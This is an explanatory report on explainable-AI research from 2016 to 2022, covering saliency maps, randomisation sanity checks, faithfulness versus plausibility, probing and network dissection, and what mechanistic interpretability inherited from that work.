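# What explainable AI research of 2016–2022 established, and what mechanistic interpretability inherited or rediscovered

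## Three research communities and the terms they share

Interpretability is the effort to find out what neural networks have learned and why they produce the outputs they do. It is needed because, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, developers specify how a network learns but not what it learns.

Three research communities have tried to explain how machine learning models work, often with little contact between them. Explainable AI (XAI) developed around image classifiers and tabular data. A second community formed within natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers process human language. Researchers in the ​youngest field, mechanistic interpretability, try to reverse-engineer the computations inside a network. Between 2016 and 2022, the two older communities built many explanation methods and discovered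 how those methods fail. When mechanistic interpretability researchers turned to language models in 2021, NLP researchers began to complain that the newcomers were reinventing old tools. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) chronicles the dispute. Whether the complaint is fair depends on the method and the dates.

### What a network computes

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations. For example, a toy classifier might sort two-pixel pictures into "cat" and "dog". A layer of three neurons sits between its input and output. Each neuron multiplies the pixels' brightnesses by its own weights, adds the results and replaces a negative total with zero. The resulting number is the neuron's activation. Suppose the left pixel has brightness 0.8 and the right pixel 0.2. The first neuron has weights 2 and −1, so its activation is 1.6 − 0.2 = 1.4. The second has weights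 −1 and 3, so its total is −0.8 + 0.6 = −0.2 and its activation is 0. The third has weights 1 and 0, so its activation is 0.8.

The output layer turns the activations into a score for each class. The cat score is 1.5 times the first activation minus the second, or 2.1. The dog score is half the first activation plus twice the second, or 0.7. The third neuron has a weight of zero in both scores. The softmax then raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum, which gives "cat" a probability of 0.80.

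The gradient of the cat score is the list of its slopes, one for each input. Raising the left pixel from 0.8 to 0.81 lifts the score by 0.03, a slope of 3. The slope for the right pixel is −1.5. The second neuron doesn't affect either slope, because its output is zero and stays zero when the picture changes slightly.

Real image classifiers have many layers and far more weights, but they also output a probability for each class on a fixed list. A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next in the text. To write a paragraph, the model picks a token, adds it to the text and runs again.

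Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, and every layer adds something to it:

new vector = old vector + output of the attention heads + output of a block of neurons

The neurons are the same kind as those in the toy classifier. Attention heads move information between tokens. For each position, a head computes a query vector q, a key vector k and a value vector v. The weight that position t gives to position s is the softmax, over all positions available to t, of q_t · k_s / √d, where d is the dimension of the query and key vectors. The head sums the value vectors using these weights and writes a transformed version of the sum into the vector at t. Saphra and Wiegreffe give induction heads as an example. On the input ABABA, heads that locate an earlier A work with heads that attend to the token after it, and the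 model predicts B.

An explanation of a classifier's output has to cover only one decision, such as why the model labelled an image "cat". A language model's answer is a series of decisions, and most methods for tracing its computations explain one token at a time. Barez and colleagues list behaviour that unfolds over many tokens as an unsolved problem.

### Who explains what to whom

XAI in its modern form dates from about 2016, although the term is older. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, searched a large index of academic papers and found one paper on "explainable artificial intelligence" in each of 2004, 2005 and 2006, two in 2017 and 22 in 2018, with rapid growth afterwards. In May 2017 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, launched a four-year XAI programme. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, say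 it was intended for end users who depend on a system's decisions, such as an intelligence analyst who must decide whether a flagged item deserves a closer look. These users want to know "Why did you do that?" and "When can I trust you?" *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) still puts users' trust first, and counts regulators, compliance officers and non-experts among the users. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, reviewed 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced an XAI method. Most of the methods explained single predictions, usually by scoring the importance of each part of the input. Although XAI was meant to help users, only one paper in five tested its explanations on them, and one in three offered only examples that looked convincing.

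NLP interpretability also took shape around 2016. Researchers first studied recurrent networks, which process a sentence one word at a time and carry a running summary forward, and later transformers such as Google's BERT. Belinkov and Glass (2018), in *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing*, list what linguistic information a network captures as a primary question. Older language systems had often used categories that people could recognise, such as parts of speech, and researchers wanted to know whether the new networks had learned the same categories on their own. Their standard tool was the probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from a network's activations. Shi and colleagues, for instance, ran already-trained translation networks on annotated sentences and trained a simple classifier to predict syntactic properties from the recorded activations. The audience was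 mostly other researchers. Belinkov and Glass considered explaining individual predictions, the central concern of XAI, a relatively neglected area. The community gathered at the BlackboxNLP workshop, whose first meeting in October 2018 drew 75 submissions and more than 600 sign-ups, according to Alishahi, Chrupała and Linzen's report, *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP* (2019).

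Mechanistic interpretability began in 2020 with work on image classifiers, when Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, coined the name. It moved to transformer language models the following year. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) contrasts the field's typical question, "How did my model solve this general class of problems?", with the one that drove most XAI methods, "Why did my model make this particular decision?" *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) describes the goal as a complete specification of a network's computation, possibly as explicit as pseudocode, and gives AI safety as the motive. Such explanations are therefore for researchers and developers who want to monitor a model for signs of dangerous reasoning, edit it, or predict its behavior in new situations. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*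 (2026) links the field closely to the AI company Anthropic and to the AI safety and Effective Altruism communities, though academic laboratories increasingly pursue it too. It also describes a recent split between an ambitious camp, which hopes for a full explanatory theory, and a pragmatic camp, which is content with targeted interventions.

The boundaries between these communities depend partly on definition. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka treat mechanistic interpretability as a branch of XAI. Barez and colleagues define it by method, requiring that the work engage with a model's internals and make causal claims. Some NLP research from 2018 would meet that definition. Saphra and Wiegreffe instead sort papers by whether their lead authors entered the field through NLP conferences or through AI safety. This social boundary is more useful for studying who learned from whom, because a definition by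 method would place both sides of the dispute in the same field.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation can convince people and still misdescribe the model. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) asked researchers to distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to humans, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. In the toy classifier, "it answered cat because its third neuron detected a bright left pixel" is plausible, since that neuron's activation always equals the brightness of the left pixel, but it is unfaithful because neither score uses the neuron.

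In their example, a judge receives a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because it encourages the judge to rely on reasons that played no part in the prediction.

Jacovi and Goldberg concluded that human judgement has no place in a test of faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Measuring whether users make better decisions does not test faithfulness either. For example, a heat map over a text could highlight random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the sensible-looking maps and do better at their task, although the highlighted tokens had nothing to do with the model's decisions. This position conflicts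 directly with the DARPA programme, which, as Gunning and Aha explain, judged explanations by how they helped human users. Both standards are legitimate, but a method can meet either one and fail the other, so success in a user study does not show that its explanations are faithful. Nauta and colleagues repeat the point that when an explanation looks odd, the fault may lie in the model's reasoning or in the explanation method, and people cannot tell which by looking at it.

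Tests that leave people out need some other stand-in for the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg found three assumptions behind the tests then in use:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning. A method that explains two such models differently is then unfaithful.
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Explanations should then stay stable under small changes.
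- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and their contributions are independent. A researcher can then erase the words that a heat map ranks highest and check whether the prediction changes.

None of these assumptions is reliable. Barez and colleagues contradict the first, arguing that models with identical behaviour may run radically different computations, which they give as a reason to look inside models. Jacovi and Goldberg did not necessarily endorse the third. They also argued that every explanation simplifies, so a determined critic will always find an input on which it is wrong, and counterexamples would eventually rule out every method. They wanted researchers instead to measure degrees of faithfulness and to say for which models, tasks and inputs a method is faithful enough to use.

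### Observing and intervening

A researcher can study part of a network by observing its activations, as a probe does, or by changing them. One way to change them is ablation, which sets a neuron to zero. In the toy classifier, a probe on the third neuron would recover the brightness of the left pixel perfectly, but ablating that neuron leaves the probability of "cat" at 0.80. Ablating the first neuron brings both scores to 0 and lowers the probability to 0.50. Observing the activations alone would not have revealed that the first neuron affects the output and the third does not.

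The same gap appears in working systems. Belinkov and Glass cite a study by Vanmassenhove and colleagues, who trained a classifier on the internal vectors of a translation network. The classifier predicted the tense of the sentence correctly about 90% of the time, but only 79% of the translations had the correct tense, so some of the information in the vectors never reached the output. Belinkov and Glass judged that most analysis of language networks up to 2018 measured correlation but not causation.

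They credited some progress to a paper by Giulianelli and colleagues, which won the best paper award at the first BlackboxNLP workshop. Giulianelli and colleagues trained probes to tell from a recurrent network's activations whether the subject of a sentence was singular or plural. When a probe gave the wrong answer, they adjusted the activations to correct it. The network then made fewer subject-verb agreement errors, and the effect lasted through the sentence, which is evidence that the network used the information. Seven years later, Sharkey and colleagues' list of open problems in mechanistic interpretability still included the fact that probes detect correlations rather than causal variables.

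Interventions also have limits. According to Barez and colleagues, saying that a neuron stands for the concept "blue" would require showing that its activation is high at the word "blue" and near zero elsewhere, and that manipulating it moves the model's output towards or away from blue-related concepts. This combines both kinds of evidence, but they warn that showing an intervention changes a behaviour is much weaker than precisely identifying the mechanism behind it. Other parts of the network may do the same job, and the experiment would not reveal them.

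### Inherited, rediscovered, parallel or new

This report uses four words to describe how a later finding relates to an earlier one. A lesson is *inherited* if the later paper cites the earlier one for that point or shares an author with it. It is *rediscovered* if the later paper makes the same point with neither link. Two papers are *parallel* if they appeared within about a year of each other, too close together for a missing citation to mean much. A lesson is *new* if a search finds no precedent.

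The rule relies on citations, and a missing citation does not prove ignorance. Authors may know a result but not cite it because they lack space or consider it common knowledge. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that until mid-2023 mechanistic researchers shared most of their work on blogs, forums and chat servers or at invitation-only workshops, where no reviewer asks for missing references. A citation can also suggest influence where there was none, if the authors found the earlier paper only after finishing their own.

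Researchers can also lose track of who introduced a technique. Activation patching means copying activations from one run of a model into another and measuring how the output changes. A widely read 2022 guide by Neel Nanda, a leading mechanistic researcher, attributed it to a paper by Meng and colleagues from that year. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace its first use on neural networks to two 2020 papers, by Vig and colleagues and by Geiger and colleagues. The guide's attribution shows that the technique's origin had been overlooked, but not that anyone reinvented it, since Meng and colleagues may have taken it from earlier work.

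The charge of rediscovery comes mostly from NLP researchers. Saphra and Wiegreffe collected it from these researchers' social media posts, and Saphra had herself submitted work to the first BlackboxNLP workshop. The two also report that many NLP researchers did not know a mechanistic community was growing outside the usual venues.

"New" is the least secure of the four verdicts because it rests on a search that found nothing. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka found only 23 publications for 2024 when they searched their index for mechanistic interpretability together with machine learning, and they warn that such databases leave out work on blogs and forums. Searches also miss papers because the same idea often has several names. Alishahi and colleagues observed that by 2018 the probe already had four: auxiliary task, diagnostic classifier, probing and decoding. Faithfulness has been called "fidelity",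 "accountability" and "descriptive accuracy", among other names. A search for any one of these terms will miss papers that use the others.

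## 2016–2019: Saliency maps and the tests many of them failed

A saliency map colours the pixels of an image by how much each one contributed to a classifier's output. If a network labels a photograph "junco", a small North American bird, the map should show whether the label came from the bird or from the branch behind it. By 2017 researchers had many ways to make these maps, and they often chose among them by how sensible the maps looked. Experiments then showed that one widely used method produced almost the same map for a trained network as for one with random weights.

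### Five ways to score a pixel

The simplest map shows the gradient. In the toy classifier from the previous section, the cat score has a slope of 3 for the left pixel and −1.5 for the right pixel. The map marks the left pixel as evidence for "cat" and the right pixel as weaker evidence against it.

Gradient times input multiplies each slope by the pixel's brightness. With brightnesses of 0.8 and 0.2, the left pixel scores 2.4 and the right pixel −0.3. These add up to 2.1, which is the cat score. The match is exact because the toy network's neurons, unlike those in most real networks, add no constant (a "bias") to their totals.

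Guided backpropagation changes how a program computes the gradient. Normally, the program works backwards from the class score and blocks the signal at any neuron whose activation was zero. Guided backpropagation also blocks every negative signal. Suppose both pixels have brightness 0.5. The first two neurons are now active, and the second lowers the cat score with a weight of −1. The gradient is 4 for the left pixel and −4.5 for the right, but guided backpropagation blocks the second neuron's signal and gives 3 and −1.5. If training had set the second neuron's weight to −5, the gradient would be 8 and −16.5, but the guided scores would be the same.

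Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the class score and divides it among the neurons layer by layer, back to the input. A neuron that computed the total Σ w_j x_j passes the fraction w_i x_i / Σ w_j x_j of its share to input i. For the first picture, the whole cat score of 2.1 goes to the first neuron, whose total was 1.6 − 0.2 = 1.4. The left pixel receives 2.1 × 1.6/1.4 = 2.4 and the right pixel −0.3, the same as gradient times input. The two methods agree in any network of this kind without biases, though some variants of LRP divide the score differently.

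Gradients miss features whose effect has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this with a network of one neuron, where ReLU is the operation that replaces negative numbers with zero:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, and so is gradient times input, although moving x from 0 to 2 changed the output from 0 to 1. Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight path to the input x from a baseline x′, which stands for the absence of any features. For images the usual baseline is a black picture. The score of feature i is

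IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

In the example, the baseline is 0. The gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second half, so its average is 1/2. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, the full change in the output. In general, the scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. A program approximates the integral by calculating the gradient at 20 to 300 points along the path.

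Sundararajan and colleagues argued from axioms because they found no experiment that could separate a map's errors from other causes. If altering the highest-scoring pixels barely changes the output, the cause may be the map, the network or the altered image, which resembles nothing in the training data. Their sensitivity axiom requires a non-zero score for a feature whenever the input and the baseline differ only in that feature and produce different outputs. The gradient and guided backpropagation violate it. Their implementation invariance axiom requires identical scores for two networks that compute the same function. LRP violates it because its scores depend on how the network arranges its intermediate steps.

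The axioms still leave a choice of method. Shapley values, the basis of the popular SHAP method, are computed by switching features from their baseline to their actual values one at a time and averaging each feature's effect over all possible orders. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients attributes the whole change in output to x₁, while Shapley values give each feature 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues admitted that preferring one answer to the other seemed somewhat subjective.

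### Comparing a trained network with a random one

None of these axioms requires a map to reflect what a network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether maps do. They drew maps for a trained network, replaced its weights with random ones, and drew the maps again. If a method's maps stay the same, they cannot help explain what the network learned.

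They ran most of their tests on photographs with Inception v3, a large network trained on ImageNet. They also used smaller networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing). In one test they randomised the weights cumulatively from the output layer down, in 17 steps for Inception. In another they randomised one layer at a time and left the others intact. In a separate test they shuffled the training labels and trained networks on them until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the labels. Such a network does no better than chance on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

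They measured the similarity of two maps in four ways. The first two used Spearman's rank correlation, which compares how the maps rank the pixels, once with signed scores and once with absolute values. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares the maps patch by patch, and the fourth compares the directions of their edges. To calibrate these measures, they compared the gradient maps of 50 images with pure noise, and all four measures were within 0.002 of zero.

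Guided backpropagation failed because its maps did not change on any architecture or dataset, however much of the network was randomised. For a network trained to estimate children's ages from bone X-rays, the guided maps before and after randomisation were virtually indistinguishable. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a guided map by a coarser Grad-CAM map, also failed. The plain gradient passed, and so did Grad-CAM itself, which weights the channels of the last convolutional layer by their average gradients and adds them up.

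Gradient times input and integrated gradients gave mixed results. After several blocks of Inception had been randomized, the outline of a junco was still visible in their maps, and the maps' absolute values still correlated highly with those of the original maps. With signs included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layer was randomized. When a model was trained on shuffled labels, many signs in the maps flipped, but the digit was still clearly visible, and an analyst could have mistaken the map for a legitimate explanation.

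Adebayo and colleagues found that the failing maps looked strikingly like the output of an edge detector, a classical image-processing tool that uses no neural network. They showed how edges can get into a map with a network of one convolutional layer, which applies the same small filter across the image. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby neurons are active. Within a uniform region that pattern stays the same, so the gradient is constant, and at an edge the pattern changes. Even a random filter will therefore outline the objects in a picture. Methods that multiply by the input also pick up structure directly from the image. When Adebayo and colleagues multiplied images by random vectors, the image still dominated the product, especially for digits on a black background.

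Adebayo and colleagues cite precedents for the finding about guided backpropagation. Mahendran and Vedaldi had reported in 2016 that some backpropagation-based maps barely depend on which neuron they are supposed to explain. Nie and colleagues had argued mathematically, earlier in 2018, that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image. Adebayo and colleagues added a test that anyone could run on any method.

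### Disputes over the randomisation test

*Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), an earlier workshop paper by four of the same authors, had made a broader claim: random and trained networks give explanations that are similar both visually and quantitatively. In a reply, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) traced the similarity for integrated gradients to two choices in the analysis. The workshop paper had dropped the signs of the scores and had included black pixels, which make up nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image and score exactly zero against a black baseline for any network. Sharing so many zeros automatically gives two maps a high rank correlation.

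On the remaining pixels, randomising the output layer reduced the correlation of absolute values to about 0.4, roughly what multiplying the same image by two different samples of random noise would give (0.424 in their simulation). With signs included, the correlation fell to zero. *Sanity Checks* accordingly reports correlations with and without signs. Whether integrated gradients passes the test therefore depends on how the map is displayed. Its values change when the weights change, but a picture that shows only their size can hide this. Sundararajan and Taly, who had helped to invent the method, agreed that the visualisations needed more work.

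*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) at first strengthened the case against guided backpropagation. It examined eight methods that replace the gradient's backward rule with a custom one, and found that the maps from seven of them, including guided backpropagation and LRP, did not depend on the weights of later layers. The exception was DeepLIFT, a relative of LRP that measures activations against a reference input. The result cannot cover every variant of LRP, because LRP's basic rule matches gradient times input in networks without biases, and gradient times input does depend on later layers.

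Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, attributed the similarity between maps from random and trained networks to the choice of tasks. An MNIST image contains only a digit. A random network may respond to the digit simply because it is there, and a trained network should respond to it, so similar maps could both be right. ImageNet photographs mostly show one centred object, so they could have the same effect.

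They therefore built tasks in which the correct map differs from what a random network would highlight. In one, they pasted pairs of small ImageNet pictures side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from the first of two groups of classes. The network was about 77% accurate. Its guided backpropagation map highlighted only the espresso, while a random network's map highlighted both halves. In another task, they added a rectangle or a circle to MNIST digits and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both highlighted the object each network was trained to name.

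These results show that guided maps can respond to training, although the evidence is example maps, not similarity scores over many images. A user looking at the guided map of an ordinary photograph still could not tell whether the network had learned anything. Yona and Greenfeld's broader worry was that the test is too easy, because if both methods pass it on a well-designed task, the test gives no reason to prefer either.

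Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, criticised the measurement used in the randomisation test. Several of them had invented LRP, which had scored poorly on that test. They ran a different test on 1,000 ImageNet images, replacing the 30 highest-scoring patches of each with blurred copies and recording how far the network's output fell. Guided backpropagation and several variants of LRP clearly beat the plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients, almost reversing the ranking from the randomisation test.

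Part of the discrepancy comes from SSIM. One factor in its formula is

(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

where σ_AB is the covariance of two maps A and B, the other σ terms are their variances, and C₂ is a small constant. Two maps of unrelated noise have a covariance of zero, so their similarity is close to zero. A method that ignored the network and returned fresh noise every time would get an excellent score. Gradient maps of deep networks are noisy, which helps them to pass.

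The rest comes from the randomisation itself. When only the top layers are randomised, the lower layers still work as before, and if they do not respond to a patch of lake or grass, the layers above them cannot either. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose two groups contain the same number of activations, but those in one group are at least ten times as large. By their theorem, under random weights the weaker group has at most about a 3% chance of contributing more to a neuron. In networks with skip connections, which copy activations past a layer, randomising one layer may leave the class scores largely unchanged, and a faithful map should then stay largely unchanged too.

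Binder and colleagues accepted the test as a yes-or-no check on whether the weights affect the explanation at all, but rejected it as a way to rank methods that pass. Their own blurring test relies on partly blurred images, which are unlike the training data, a weakness that Sundararajan and colleagues had pointed out. Later work on removing features, including tests that retrain the network after each removal, addresses this problem.

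### Shifting and perturbing the image

Randomisation changes the model and checks that the map changes too. A year earlier, *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues, 2017) had run the opposite test, changing the image's pixel values in a way that made no difference to the model and checking that the map stayed the same. Adebayo and Been Kim worked on both papers.

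They trained a network on MNIST with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Then they subtracted 1 from every pixel, giving values from −1 to 0, and adjusted the biases of the first layer to cancel the shift. The two networks had identical weights and made identical predictions, with an accuracy of 98.3%. In the toy classifier, the same shift changes the left pixel to −0.2 and the right pixel to −0.8, but the slopes are still 3 and −1.5. Gradient times input now gives the left pixel −0.6 instead of 2.4, and the right pixel 1.2 instead of −0.3. Both signs have flipped, although the classifier's output is unchanged.

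The experiment confirmed this for gradient times input and for LRP with its standard reference point. Integrated gradients failed with a baseline of zeros but passed with a baseline of black, because the value for black shifts with the data. Kindermans and colleagues then made the black baseline fail too, by adding a faint checkerboard to every image instead of a uniform shift. They also designed a change to the images that made a hand-drawn cat appear in the maps for a digit. Only PatternAttribution, which estimates its reference point from the covariance of the data, was unaffected.

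| Method | Trained versus random network | Uniform shift of the pixel values |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changes | Map stays the same |
| Guided backpropagation | Map stays almost the same | Map stays the same |
| Gradient times input | Signs change, outline stays | Map changes |
| Integrated gradients | Signs change, outline stays | Depends on the baseline |

A good method's explanations should change in the first test and stay the same in the second. Guided backpropagation passes the second test, but so would an edge detector, since adding the same amount to every pixel moves no edges. PatternAttribution did best under shifts, but Sixt and colleagues later found that it and six other methods ignore a network's later layers. Whether integrated gradients fails depends on an unstated choice of baseline. If the researcher shifts the baseline by the same checkerboard as the data, the scores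 do not change. Kindermans and colleagues recommended normalising the data first, but warned that this would not cover every transformation. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) applies the idea to a network's weights. It changes the weights without changing the function, then checks whether decisions based on gradients, such as which weights to remove, stay the same.

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, looked for small changes to an image that alter its saliency map but not its predicted label. They took 512 ImageNet images that the network SqueezeNet classified correctly and allowed each pixel to change by at most 8 brightness levels, too little for a person to notice. One attack lowered the scores of the pixels that had ranked highest. Another moved the map's centre of mass as far as possible, and a third concentrated the scores in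 a chosen region. Each attack took up to 300 small gradient steps toward its objective.

Even random changes of the same size disturbed the details of the maps. On average, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000, although the overall shape of the maps survived. The deliberate attacks did far more damage. In one example, the network still recognised a trailer truck, but the maps now highlighted a cloud above it. Integrated gradients was harder to attack than the plain gradient or DeepLIFT, but the attacks worked on all three. They also worked on influence functions, which score training images instead of pixels. On average, only two of the five most influential training images stayed in the top five.

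Ghorbani and colleagues explain the effect by the network's curvature. A small change δ to the image changes the gradient by about Hδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives. For a single neuron S = g(w·x), the worst change of size ε per pixel alters every score by the relative amount ε‖w‖₁ g″/g′, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. If the length of w is fixed, that sum can grow with the number of pixels, so changes too small to see can add up in a large image. A single neuron's scores all grow or shrink by the same factor, so rearranging the map takes several neurons.

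They concluded that the network itself is fragile and that the map accurately reflects this. The gradient correctly describes the network's slopes at both the original image and the altered one, and those slopes really are different. An unstable map therefore does not prove that the method is unfaithful, which is one reason Jacovi and Goldberg later doubted that stability could serve as a test of faithfulness. Instability is still a practical problem, for instance for a doctor who uses a map to decide where to take a biopsy.

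### What a score cannot reveal

People who read a saliency map usually want to know how the model's output would change if the input were different. For example, a loan applicant wants to know whether a higher credit score would help, and a hospital whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that integrated gradients and SHAP cannot, in general, be used to answer such questions.

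An integrated gradients score does not show whether a small increase in an input would raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged. In the saturation example, x gets a score of 1 at x = 2 because the output has risen by 1 since the baseline, but the function is flat at that point. The function x/2 also goes from 0 to 1 between x = 0 and x = 2, and it is still rising at 2. A third function could climb from 0 to 2 at x = 1 and fall back to 1 at x = 2, where it is still falling. In all three cases x gets a score of 1. The gradient at x = 2 does show the effect of a small change, and it is 0 for the original function.

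The theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the score that its own function would give it. The proof makes two further assumptions:

- The baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about. A black image is usually far enough away.
- The set of possible models is rich enough to contain functions that behave in any specified way near the input and continue outside that neighbourhood in a few straight pieces. Moderately large ReLU networks meet this condition.

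Then for any behaviour near the input, and any score at all, some model has both. It follows that any rule for guessing the model's behaviour from the score alone satisfies

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

where sensitivity is the rule's worst-case rate of detecting the behaviour when it is present, and specificity its worst-case rate of correctly reporting that it is absent. A coin flip does equally well.

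The theorem rules out two common inferences: that raising a feature with a positive score will raise the output, and that a feature with a score of zero doesn't matter. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' outcomes. The plain gradient is still reliable for small enough changes, and most methods are correct for linear models.

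The theorem is about the worst case, so the methods might still work on networks trained in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and compared the scores with what happened when they changed one feature at a time. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to chance in almost every case. On the five tabular datasets, the gradient and LIME, which fits a linear model to the outputs near the input, sometimes did much better. On the three image datasets, every method was near chance. The image result is less damaging than it sounds, because the experiment treated single pixels as features, and people read a map by regions.

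Their alternative is to query the model directly. For ten features and a model whose output changes no faster than its input, about 20,000 evaluations are enough to test whether a 5% change in a feature moves the output by more than 1%. The method gives no false positives and detects over 90% of the cases. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) adds a computer-checked theorem about a different weakness, which is that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once, because equally good models can disagree about which of two such features matters more.

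### The random network as a control

Randomisation has become a routine check in XAI. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of methods for evaluating explanations, lists it and the constant shift among the standard metrics. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls it necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass and still be useless for the task at hand. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) cites the criticism by Binder and colleagues but still runs the test as one of several diagnostics. SplitLRP, one of the methods in that paper, produced almost identical maps after the last three layers of a network were randomised, with a rank correlation of about 1.00.

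Whatever the explanation method, a map's visual appeal is not evidence that it explains the network, so a researcher should compare the map with something that does not depend on the network, such as an edge detector's output or the image itself. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), for example, compares explanations of a model of the Earth's weather and climate with the raw input, and also with explanations of five random networks.

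The explanation of a trained model must also differ from the explanation of a random one. To meet the critics' objections, this comparison should keep the signs of the scores, check that noise would fail, and use a task on which a random network would not highlight the right region by accident.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) extends the requirement to probes, sparse autoencoders and circuits, and cites the 2018 saliency experiment as a precedent. Its title refers to a 2009 brain-scanning study in which a standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. In the paper's demonstration, a probe on a BERT language model with random weights predicted whether film reviews were positive or negative with above-chance accuracy. The paper therefore proposes that a finding about a trained network should have to beat the same analysis of a randomised network, not just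 chance.

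## 2017–2020: Finding human concepts in units and directions

Even a faithful saliency map shows only where in an image the evidence for a label lies. If the map of a zebra is bright along the flank, the network may have responded to the stripes, the black and white colours, or the animal's outline. From 2017, researchers looked inside image classifiers for concepts that people have words for. Some matched concepts to single units of the network, and others to directions, which combine many units.

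### Labelling single units

Each filter in a convolutional layer produces an activation map, a coarse grid with one activation for each position in the image. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) treated each filter as a unit and checked whether its map picks out a concept. They assembled Broden, a collection of images labelled with 1,197 concepts ranging from colours and textures to objects and scenes. Most labels mark the exact pixels that show the concept.

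For each unit, they found the activation level that it exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in the dataset. They enlarged its activation maps to the size of the images and kept the region M above that level. Then they compared M with the region L that carries the label of a concept, adding up over the images:

IoU = Σ |M ∩ L| / Σ |M ∪ L|

This score, intersection over union, is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. A unit counted as a detector for its best-matching concept if the score was above 0.04. This threshold is lenient. If a unit's region and the lamps in the images each cover 1,000 pixels, an overlap of 77 pixels is enough. Changing the threshold changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

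Online workers then judged whether the labels described the image patches that most activated each unit in AlexNet, an early image classifier trained here to recognise scenes. Among units that people could interpret in the last convolutional layer, the workers accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of labels written by other people. In the first layer they accepted only 37% of the automatic labels, because Broden contains few labels for what those units detect. A unit will look uninterpretable if it responds to something that Broden doesn't label.

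Szegedy and colleagues had earlier reported that single units are no easier to interpret than random combinations of units. If so, a label on a unit would reveal nothing special about that unit. Bau and colleagues tested this by rotating the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer. They multiplied the layer's activations f(x) by a random rotation matrix Q, so that each new unit was a mixture of the old ones. With only two units, a rotation by 45 degrees gives

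r₁ = (a₁ − a₂)/√2 and r₂ = (a₁ + a₂)/√2

If a₁ detects lamps and a₂ detects dogs, r₂ responds to both and matches neither label well. The rotation loses no information, since the next layer could multiply by the transpose of Q to recover the original activations, which would leave the network's predictions unchanged.

After the rotation, the layer had detectors for 80% fewer concepts. Partial rotations reduced the number gradually. Training had therefore aligned concepts with individual units more closely than with random directions. This alignment is separate from accuracy, which the rotation does not change. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a longer version of the study with funding from DARPA's XAI programme, repeats the conclusion.

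### Concepts spread over several units

The rotation experiment shows that individual units match concepts better than random directions do, but a direction trained to match a concept might do better than either. Fong and Vedaldi (2018) expected this in *Net2Vec* because a layer usually has far fewer units than the network needs concepts, so at least some concepts must share units. The superposition hypothesis later started from a similar mismatch.

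They took 682 Broden concepts with pixel labels and trained a weight w_k for every unit k in a layer. The combined detector marks a pixel as part of the concept if

Σ_k w_k · 1(A_k > T_k) > 0

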